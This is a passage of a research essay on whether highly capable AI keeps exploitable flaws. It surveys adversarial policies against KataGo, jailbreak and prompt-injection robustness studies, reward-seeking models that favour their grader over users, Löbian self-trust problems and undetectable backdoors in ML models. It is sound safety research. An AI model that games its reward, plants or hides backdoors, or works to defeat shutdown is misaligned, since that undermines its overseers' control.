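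Simple arithmetic shows why this might happen. If all 10,000 rounds of training use the same task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded up to 10,000 times, and so can reward-seeking. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one of them can be rewarded at most 100 times, while reward-seeking can still be rewarded up to 10,000 times.

*Physics of RL*, an online post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires roughly the same multiple of extra diversity.

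The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One project on one model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

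If varied training does produce models that chase their score, it will make them more consistent in one important way, because a single aim will replace many separate habits. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that future failures will mostly be accidents. When the score differs from what people want, a model that always chases it will fail in the same direction each time, which is bias. Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this. They believe the goals in their own tasks were well specified, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing.

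A reward-seeker could also be easier to manipulate than a model with many unrelated habits. Anyone who could convince it that an action would earn a high score could influence its behaviour on almost any task. To do that to a superintelligence, they would need a false signal that it couldn't recognise as false.

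## Whether superhuman skill removes blind spots to hostile inputs

Programs that play the board game Go are the best test so far of whether a system can be far better than people at a task and still fall for a trap that a person would avoid. The strongest have been better than any human for years. They also train by playing against an opponent that is trying to win, so they get constant practice against hostile moves. If skill alone removed blind spots, it should have removed theirs.

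### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores possible continuations, concentrating on the moves with high probabilities and using the network's estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. Go programmers call each step of this search a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches before it plays.

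KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's choices and its predictions of the winner better match the results. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples. In theory, an idealized version of this process ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no real program gets that far, but one might expect self-play to find and remove the easy exploits.

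### An opponent that plays badly and wins

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It learned much as KataGo does, except that it always played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

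Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo would pass while it was behind on points under the rules that computer programs use. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

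The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned a completely different attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, often around a small group of the adversary's own. It also surrounds the ring from outside, fills the ring's liberties and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this "cyclic" adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

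At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. More search helps KataGo, but the search uses the same network to evaluate positions, and the network evaluates the ring incorrectly.

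The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes two sample games in which KataGo avoided the trap at ten million visits. The adversary lost those games by 127.5 and 282.5 points, on a board with only 361 points.

A little arithmetic explains how such a large hole can coexist with such skill. Average performance weights each situation by how often it comes up, whereas worst-case performance depends only on the situation where the system does worst:

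average loss = Σ P(*x*) × L(*x*), summed over every situation *x*

worst-case loss = the largest L(*x*)

Suppose a program always loses once a vulnerable ring appears, and rings appear in one ordinary game out of 1,000. The flaw lowers its usual win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but an opponent who can produce a ring in 97 games out of 100 wins those 97. Competition in ordinary games strongly favors a high average win rate but does little to remove rare flaws that an opponent can trigger on purpose, just as training barely selects against a flaw that shows up once in 10,000 attempts.

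KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Someone had to search to find these errors, and Yudkowsky's argument works less well for such errors than for ones people can work out by thinking.

### The trap works on other programs, and people can set it

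Without further training, the cyclic adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player this weak shouldn't win any games against them. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its cyclic attack without a computer's help. This player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won one game after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

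KataGo was not efficient in Yudkowsky's sense relative to these players, because they could predict what kind of mistake it would make and how to cause it. The transfer also means that an attacker may not need access to the target, since an attack developed on a program with public code could be used against a similar one that a company keeps private.

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness came from its use of a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. That works for a line of stones or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can return to where it started, so the network might count the same liberties twice. A ring with eight liberties could then look as safe as one with sixteen. Wang and colleagues found some support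 for a flaw specific to rings. When they broke a ring by changing a single stone, activity in the network's 25th layer stayed fairly similar, but a few channels in the 26th changed sharply.

### Three attempts at a defence

In tests, superhuman Go programs did not reliably learn to avoid this trap, although it seems they should be able to, since novices can learn to defend against it once somebody explains it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). All three made attacks harder, but none held up against an adversary that trained against the defended program.

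The simplest defense was to train KataGo on the attack. In December 2022, its developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again with a slightly different cyclic attack. KataGo's developer later increased the share of these training games to a few tenths of a percent, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat the later versions too.

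One of these adversaries used a "gift attack", which doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't capture one in return, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with that rule, and one of its inputs marks which moves the rule makes illegal. The rule almost never affects which move is best, so perhaps the network had learned to ignore it. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, although KataGo resisted it better with more search.

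For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo could reliably beat all the earlier adversaries with modest search, but the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never faced the intermediate versions of KataGo, using less than 5% as much computing power as it took to train the defended program. This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

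Every adversary in the arms race used a ring. The rings varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but a person can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it had faced without learning how to defend against rings in general.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the developer's theory were the whole explanation, this should have helped a lot. The new program reached the level of top human players and won two out of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, and the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5%. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the problem, because a program that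 plays only against copies of itself may never have a reason to explore certain positions.

The table shows how adversaries trained against each program performed. The December 2023 figure at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a companion article from FAR.AI. The other figures come from Wang et al. and Tseng et al.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
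| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

These win rates don't fall steadily as KataGo gets more practice, partly because the researchers put different amounts of effort into each attack. Most are well below the first cyclic adversary's 97%, though, so the defences helped. Learning to resist any one fixed attack also took fairly little computing power. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a program that resists them all.

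Alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers may also help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network of this kind in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games that the cyclic adversary had played, it cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But those games were fixed in advance, and the earlier defences also did well on known attacks. A new adversary would be a much harder test.

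### Go in 2026

According to KataGo's training website, its first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The developers began moving self-play to transformers in late August. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against these networks. The vision transformer's losses give some reason to expect that a cyclic attack would still work, though the extra years of training on ring positions may have made it harder.

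An ordinary match that summer showed a milder weakness. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months and won the deciding game with calm, territorial play. "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect," he said, explaining that it doesn't take desperate risks even when behind.

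That probably results from self-play. KataGo's search predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, so it has little reason to play for a mistake that it wouldn't make itself. A human professional who was losing to a weaker player would set traps. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones.

The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in a normal match, while a player who knew the ring trap could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win. The two results involve different versions of the program, but they give a sense of how far worst-case performance can fall below average performance.

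### Language models

The usual concern with language models is text that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, or instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read. These failures aren't always weaknesses in the sense used here, because a misaligned model with no objection to a harmful request would lose nothing by its own standards if somebody talked it into helping. Misclassifying an email as harmless is a more straightforward error.

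Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly studied that kind of error. They attacked models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on six classification tasks, and also tested whether some models would refuse harmful requests. Size was an unreliable defence for models without special training. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model more than 50 times the size of another in its family was easier to fool.

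Training on hostile examples worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples for a given level of protection, although they used more computing power overall. They also better resisted attacks that differed slightly from those in their training, but no model reliably resisted very different attacks.

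Howe and colleagues then asked how much extra computing power an attacker needs when the defender spends more on training. For a model of a fixed size, the relationship was roughly

attack cost ∝ (defence cost)ᵇ, with *b* less than 1

when they held the attack's success rate at 2%. If *b* were 0.6, for example, a defender who spent 1,000 times as much would force the attacker to spend only about 63 times as much. The attacker therefore has the advantage at any given size. But the whole curve moved in the defender's favour as models got larger, so sufficiently large models might eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation, and all of these models are small by the standards of late 2026.

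Longer reasoning may be another defence, as more search is for KataGo. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI suggesting that models reliably become more robust when they use more computing power to answer.

Defences often look stronger in published tests than they are, because the attacks weren't designed to beat those particular defences. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to them. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas the original reports had put attack success rates close to zero. Something very similar happened in Go, where retraining defeated the old adversary but not a new one.

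Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computing power attacks needed against two models from the same family, one with half a billion parameters and one with seven billion. To succeed half the time, the most compute-intensive kind of attack needed 20 times as much computing power against the larger model as against the smaller one, and the least intensive kind needed about three times as much. Within ten attempts, the most intensive kind still succeeded 73% of the time and the least intensive kind 94%. The 20-fold and threefold increases probably overstate how much harder the larger model was to fool, because part of each increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters.

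More training didn't always help either. In another family of models, the attack that required the fewest resources succeeded 50% of the time after an early stage of training and 90% after two further stages. A developer who tested the model only at the early stage would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the final model was.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a more encouraging result from training an attacker and a defender together, much like the nine-round arms race in Go. Three established attacks that adapt to their target succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model and 7% to 25% of the time against the trained defender. A useful further test would be to train a new attacker against the finished model.

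*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences for AI agents by repeatedly adapting each attack to the defence in place. The strongest defences it found limit where the inputs to an agent's actions may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent that can take account numbers only from its user's saved contacts won't send money to an account number in a stranger's email, however convincing the email is. A superintelligence could presumably put similar limits on itself, which would make it less dependent on spotting every trick.

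### A few bugs or an endless supply

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, describes two ways to interpret the cyclic attack on KataGo. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could fix. Or it may have a huge number of errors, so that someone can always train a new adversary to find another exploit. If the bugs are few, a superintelligence would probably have fixed them long before it became dangerous. If there is always another exploit, worst-case reliability would lag behind average skill at every level, and even a superintelligence might have exploitable weaknesses.

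Some evidence suggests that the problem is temporary. More search consistently makes KataGo harder to beat, training on hostile examples makes attacks take more computation, and larger language models learn more from each example. The ring is also simple enough for novices to understand. A program that learned it properly should handle every kind of ring, which would remove most of the known weaknesses at once.

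But getting better at Go hasn't led to that step. Wang and colleagues found that the attack they developed against KataGo's strongest version also worked well on an intermediate version but not on a much earlier, weaker one, so KataGo may have acquired this weakness while it was improving. They conclude that different stages of its training have their own vulnerabilities. About a year and a half after the first attack, the retrained versions were still losing to rings of slightly different shapes, and one had a new weakness unrelated to rings.

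Measuring how hard it is to find each new exploit would help settle this. Researchers could train a new adversary against each generation of KataGo, using a fixed share of the computing power that went into the program, and see whether the adversary's win rate at high search levels falls toward zero. They could also test whether teaching a program about one kind of ring protects it against all the others, which would show that it had learned a concept. Without that broad protection, the program has probably learned only a list of examples, which is how KataGo has mostly behaved so far.

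The safest conclusion from Go is that a system can be highly skilled on average but far less reliable in the worst case, and that closing this gap takes work aimed specifically at the worst case. This is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would have no exploitable blind spots simply because it was so capable. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that deliberately searched for its own blind spots, as Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's.

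### A player that can't learn from losing

KataGo has handicaps that a general agent wouldn't share. The network in these experiments was frozen and kept no memory between games, so it could keep losing in the same way. A person who lost a huge ring of stones to an apparent beginner would want to know what had happened and be wary of rings in the next game. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but didn't test any.

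KataGo can correct itself in a limited way while someone analyses a game with it. According to the release notes for version 1.16.4, if a user follows a line of play far enough for the program to find a good move it had missed, and then steps back to an earlier position, the search is now much more likely to find that move there too. Someone still has to lead the program to the blind spot first.

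An adaptable opponent would also make the attack much harder to develop. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that would play game after game without changing or detecting the attack. A superintelligence might not let anyone have such a copy. However, the people who beat Leela Zero and FineArt didn't need copies of those programs, because they had learned the trap from games against a different one. People might similarly practise on an older or weaker AI related to the one they were worried about.

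An agent benefits from noticing a loss only if it survives. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. A general agent could learn a great deal from such a loss, but in a conflict over whether people can switch it off, it might not get another chance. The attackers would also have only one try. The best adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo. That is an extraordinary result for such a weak player, but those are poor odds for a plan that has to work on the first try.

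## Whether a reasoner can detect its own flaws

KataGo could find the ring trap only by losing to it. A superintelligence could look for its blind spots before anyone exploited them, but it would have to use the same flawed reasoning to do so, and the flaw may also distort its judgement about whether it has one.

Someone who thinks "separate" is spelled "seperate" can proofread an essay ten times without finding the mistake. Similarly, the Go program KataGo can search for longer and still misjudge rings of stones, because the search relies on the same network that misjudges them.

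A writer who is unsure of a spelling can check a dictionary, because its contents don't depend on what the writer believes. Other outside tests work for the same reason. A bug can crash a program no matter how confident the programmer is. A lost bet can also expose a flaw, but only if the agent is willing to make the bet, and the slot machine player who was afraid of the blue machine was not.

A separate checker helps if it makes different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious errors, and their misses are independent, only 1% of those errors get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, 10% still do. Real checkers are usually somewhere in between. Leela Zero, for example, lost to the ring trap much less often than KataGo did, so it might have caught many of KataGo's mistakes about rings, but not all.

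### Löb's theorem

Mathematical logic has an exact version of the problem. A proof system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A system that includes basic arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, such as "this system can prove P", written □P. To show that its own proofs are reliable, the system would have to prove □P → P for every statement P, which means that if it can prove P, then P is true.

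The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do this only for statements it can already prove. In symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P

If a system can prove that a proof of P would imply that P is true, then it can prove P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't establish that a proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement.

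The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P is true", and suppose that the system can prove □P → P. If L is provable, the system can prove "If L is provable, then P is true". It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof of L. It can therefore prove P, and since it can also prove □P → P, P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it has shown that if L is provable, then P is true, which is L itself. Since the system has now proved L, L is provable, and so P is true.

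If P is "0 = 1", the theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. If an AI used the formal system it reasons in to prove that system consistent, it would have shown that the system was inconsistent.

The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which usually assume, for example, that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics, and the paper argues that this makes them unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction.

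### A successor that an agent can't approve

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an AI that acts only on proof. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* presents a simple setting in which an agent has complete knowledge of a closed world and a goal G, which an outcome either satisfies or doesn't. The agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve G. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same proof system and follows the same rule.

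The agent knows that its successor will take an action *b* only if □(*b* → G), that is, only if the successor can prove that *b* achieves G. Before approving the successor, the agent needs to know that *b* really will achieve G. So it has to prove

□(*b* → G) → (*b* → G)

for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a particular *b* only if it can already prove *b* → G. It would therefore have to check every possible action in advance, and then it would hardly need a successor. This is the Löbian obstacle.

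*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) highlights what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Vingean Principle: an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions, just as a programmer can trust a chess program without knowing its next move. Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way to meet this requirement, and the same obstacle stops an AI that wants to rewrite its own code. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), such an AI can't even confirm that its reasoning was sound before the rewrite.

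The agent could build a successor with a slightly weaker proof system. For example, a designer could add an axiom to ordinary arithmetic stating that whatever arithmetic proves is true, then add a similar axiom about the resulting system, and continue until there are 100 such axioms. An agent using the final system could approve a successor that uses the system before it, and this could continue for 100 generations. But each successor can prove less than its builder, and after 100 generations none of the added axioms are left.

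Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a fixed level. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes replacing truth with a weaker notion, "assertibility", when an agent judges its successor's conclusions. These approaches solve parts of the problem mathematically, but they are far from a method for checking a neural network.

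The obstacle also isn't evidence that the successor is flawed, because the agent would be unable to prove that the successor's reasoning is perfect even if it were.

### Evidence instead of proof

People trust calculators without proving that arithmetic is consistent, and AI developers don't wait for proofs either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observed that AI's recent success had come from moving away from logic and toward statistical learning. This is even more true of the systems of 2026. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent can be 99.9% confident in its own judgement without being able to prove anything from that confidence.

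This is a good reply to the claim that Löb's theorem stops an AI from improving itself. The reasoning is still circular, though, because the agent has to weigh the evidence with its own judgement. Evidence from ordinary situations also reveals little about rare ones. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the flaw about 99.999% of the time.

Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would leave its own way of deciding unchanged. They studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Their first theorem covers an agent that decides all at once what to do in every situation. They consider this result unsatisfying because such an agent leaves its later versions nothing to decide, so it never has to trust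 them.

An agent that decides each case separately can have good reason to distrust itself. In one of their examples, an agent must press a red or a green button. The experimenters then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other turn. Then the buttons are worth

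red: 0.8 × 5 = $4

green: 0.2 × 10 = $2

so it presses red. If it reasons this way on both turns, it gets $5 when it could have had $10, and its low opinion of itself turns out to be accurate.

To prove their second theorem, the researchers had to assume that the agent never falls into traps like this. They admit that the agent's trust in itself then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and they go on to look for weaker assumptions. Even if they fully succeeded, they would show only that the agent had no wish to change itself, which could also be true of an agent with a serious flaw.

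With some ways of reasoning, an agent can find the faults in its own reasoning by using it to decide how to reason. A causal reasoner who expects to face Newcomb's problem can see in advance that it would do better as someone who takes one box. According to Casper, an evidential reasoner who expects the smoking lesion problem would rewrite itself to reason causally. Neither needs an outside critic, but each has to consider the problem before facing it.

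### Five dollars or ten

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to a bad decision that looks correct to it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* gives a program for such an agent. The program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*." If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

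It seems obvious that the program will find no such proof and take the $10. But let P be the statement

"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent can work this out from its own code, so its system proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, its system also proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

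Every step in the proof is valid, but the agent mistakenly treats "If I take the $10, I get $0" as information about the $10 bill. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the bill. More thinking doesn't help, and because the agent never takes the bill, it never learns what the bill was worth.

Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what it would get by taking the $10.

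Casper notes that an opponent could supply the proof instead of waiting for the agent to find it. If an agent always obeys a proof about what it will do, someone might be able to make it take any action. A standard remedy, sometimes called the chicken rule, is for the agent to defy such proofs. If it ever proves that it won't take the $10, it immediately takes the $10. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof.

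### The troll bridge

The chicken rule leaves an agent open to a stranger problem. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a river and can either swim or take a bridge. Swimming is worth 0 and crossing the bridge safely is worth 1, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The agent crosses the bridge only if it can prove that doing so is better than swimming.

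Let X be "If I cross, the troll blows up the bridge." The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I can prove X, and that I cross anyway.
2. I cross only after proving that crossing turns out well, so I have proved both that it turns out well and that it turns out badly.
3. I can also verify from my own code that I cross, so my system contains a contradiction.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.

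So a proof of X would make X true. By Löb's theorem the agent can prove X, and it swims.

An agent that requires proof can reasonably stay off this bridge, because it can't prove that its own system is consistent. But its certainty that crossing would end badly seems wrong, because it reasons as though stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Casper points out that the agent refuses whatever it originally thought the odds were. Say that it believed there was one chance in 10,000 of an explosion, and that an explosion would cost it only 0.0001. Crossing would then be worth

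0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 0.0001 ≈ 1

and the agent would still swim. An agent that learns from experience could even cross safely for years, then find the proof one day and stop.

Casper describes a way out, which is to let what the agent expects to happen if it crosses differ from what it can deduce by assuming that it crosses. This blocks the proof but may leave the agent open to a money pump. So far, repairs to this style of reasoning have tended to create new problems.

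An opponent would struggle to use either puzzle. The troll has to read the agent's code and blow up the bridge for the right reason, and the agent has to reason very rigidly. People take the $10 even though they have no settled theory of what "If I took the $10" means. A superintelligence trained on experience would probably do the same.

### Flaws that somebody has hidden

An engineer can plant a flaw in an AI that the AI itself can't discover. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a program to approve or reject loans. The program is accurate on every test the bank runs. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get an application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

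Write +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. The key lets its owner turn any application *x* into a nearly identical *x*′ for which

*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*)

where *h* is the backdoored program. The researchers' most general method uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The program checks whether small details of the application contain a valid signature, and reverses its decision if they do. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored program differs from the original. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

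This guarantee covers people who can run the program but can't look inside it, as an AI examining its own weights can. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that looking inside isn't enough to detect a backdoor. The company uses the proper training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient procedure can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights, the data and the random numbers.

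Like the safe combination, these backdoors are easy to use but hard to find, and they have far more digits. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If guessing were the only method, a machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about 10⁵³ seconds to try them all, which is far longer than the age of the universe. A more intelligent machine would do better only if it found a better method than guessing.

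Yudkowsky's argument is weaker here because the engineer with the key has information that the AI lacks and may have no practical way to get. However, the results don't show that anyone could hide such a flaw in a superintelligence. The proofs that a flaw can stay hidden from someone who reads the weights apply to models far simpler than a modern language model.

### Whether the hiding places are still safe

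The proofs that these backdoors are impossible to detect assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved. For one of the simple models, the problems concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is finding a hidden group of people who all know each other in a huge random network of acquaintances.

AI has begun to test assumptions of this kind. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from its unreleased Claude models. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, one paper describes a quantum algorithm faster than earlier methods on some of the problems behind two encryption standards, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence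 in "structured" lattices, which have extra regularities that make encryption more efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

The attack is impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would require a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the paper on backdoors, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

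The lattice backdoor doesn't seem to need the extra structure, so this attack doesn't break the assumption behind it. Cryptographers are also evaluating a separate proposed quantum algorithm that would apply to lattices in general. If it works, it would threaten the backdoor more directly, but only if the attacker had a large quantum computer.

The signature backdoor is more flexible because its makers can choose any secure signature scheme, but they could choose one that turns out to be insecure. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that Claude Mythos found a way to compromise HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a new standard, and that the US standards agency NIST dropped HAWK.

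The makers of a backdoor may not be able to replace its encryption after the AI has left their control, as a bank can when somebody finds a weakness in its own. The mathematics they chose would have to hold up for as long as they needed the backdoor, against an AI that might be better than anyone else at finding weaknesses.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An AI that suspected it had a backdoor might be able to make it harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to do this. For example, a bank that hires a company to train a model could supply the random numbers for the training itself and demand proof that the company used them. The bank would have to know exactly how the model should be trained, so this works only if it needs the company's computers and not its expertise.

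The bank could instead try to disrupt the backdoor by training the finished model a little more. That may fail, because the researchers show how to build a signature backdoor that survives the usual method of adjusting a model's weights. Adding random noise to each application can scramble the hidden signal, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design around it, and adding enough noise to stop every attack might make the model useless.

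Mathematics allows a much stronger remedy when the right answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the correct answer *f* always satisfies *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), and the model is right on 99% of inputs. To answer a suspicious question *x*, pick a random *r* and calculate

*h*(*x* + *r*) − *h*(*r*)

Each of the two inputs is completely random on its own, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%, even if *x* contains the trigger. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, though the user never learns whether there was a backdoor. Few important questions have the structure this method needs. For example, there is no obvious way to add a random number to a request to shut down.

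A capable AI might also train a replacement on its own answers to ordinary questions. If nobody without the key can find a question on which the backdoored and clean versions differ, those answers contain no usable trace of the backdoor. The AI would have to be good at training AI and have some way to make sure the replacement shared its goals.

### What language models know about themselves

Several experiments have tested how much language models know about themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes training models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether their answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the models' behaviour. This suggests that the models know something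 about themselves that an observer could not learn by watching them.

A reasoner can predict its own action without recognizing that the action is a mistake. KataGo could predict that it would build a doomed ring of stones and still rate the moves that built it highly.

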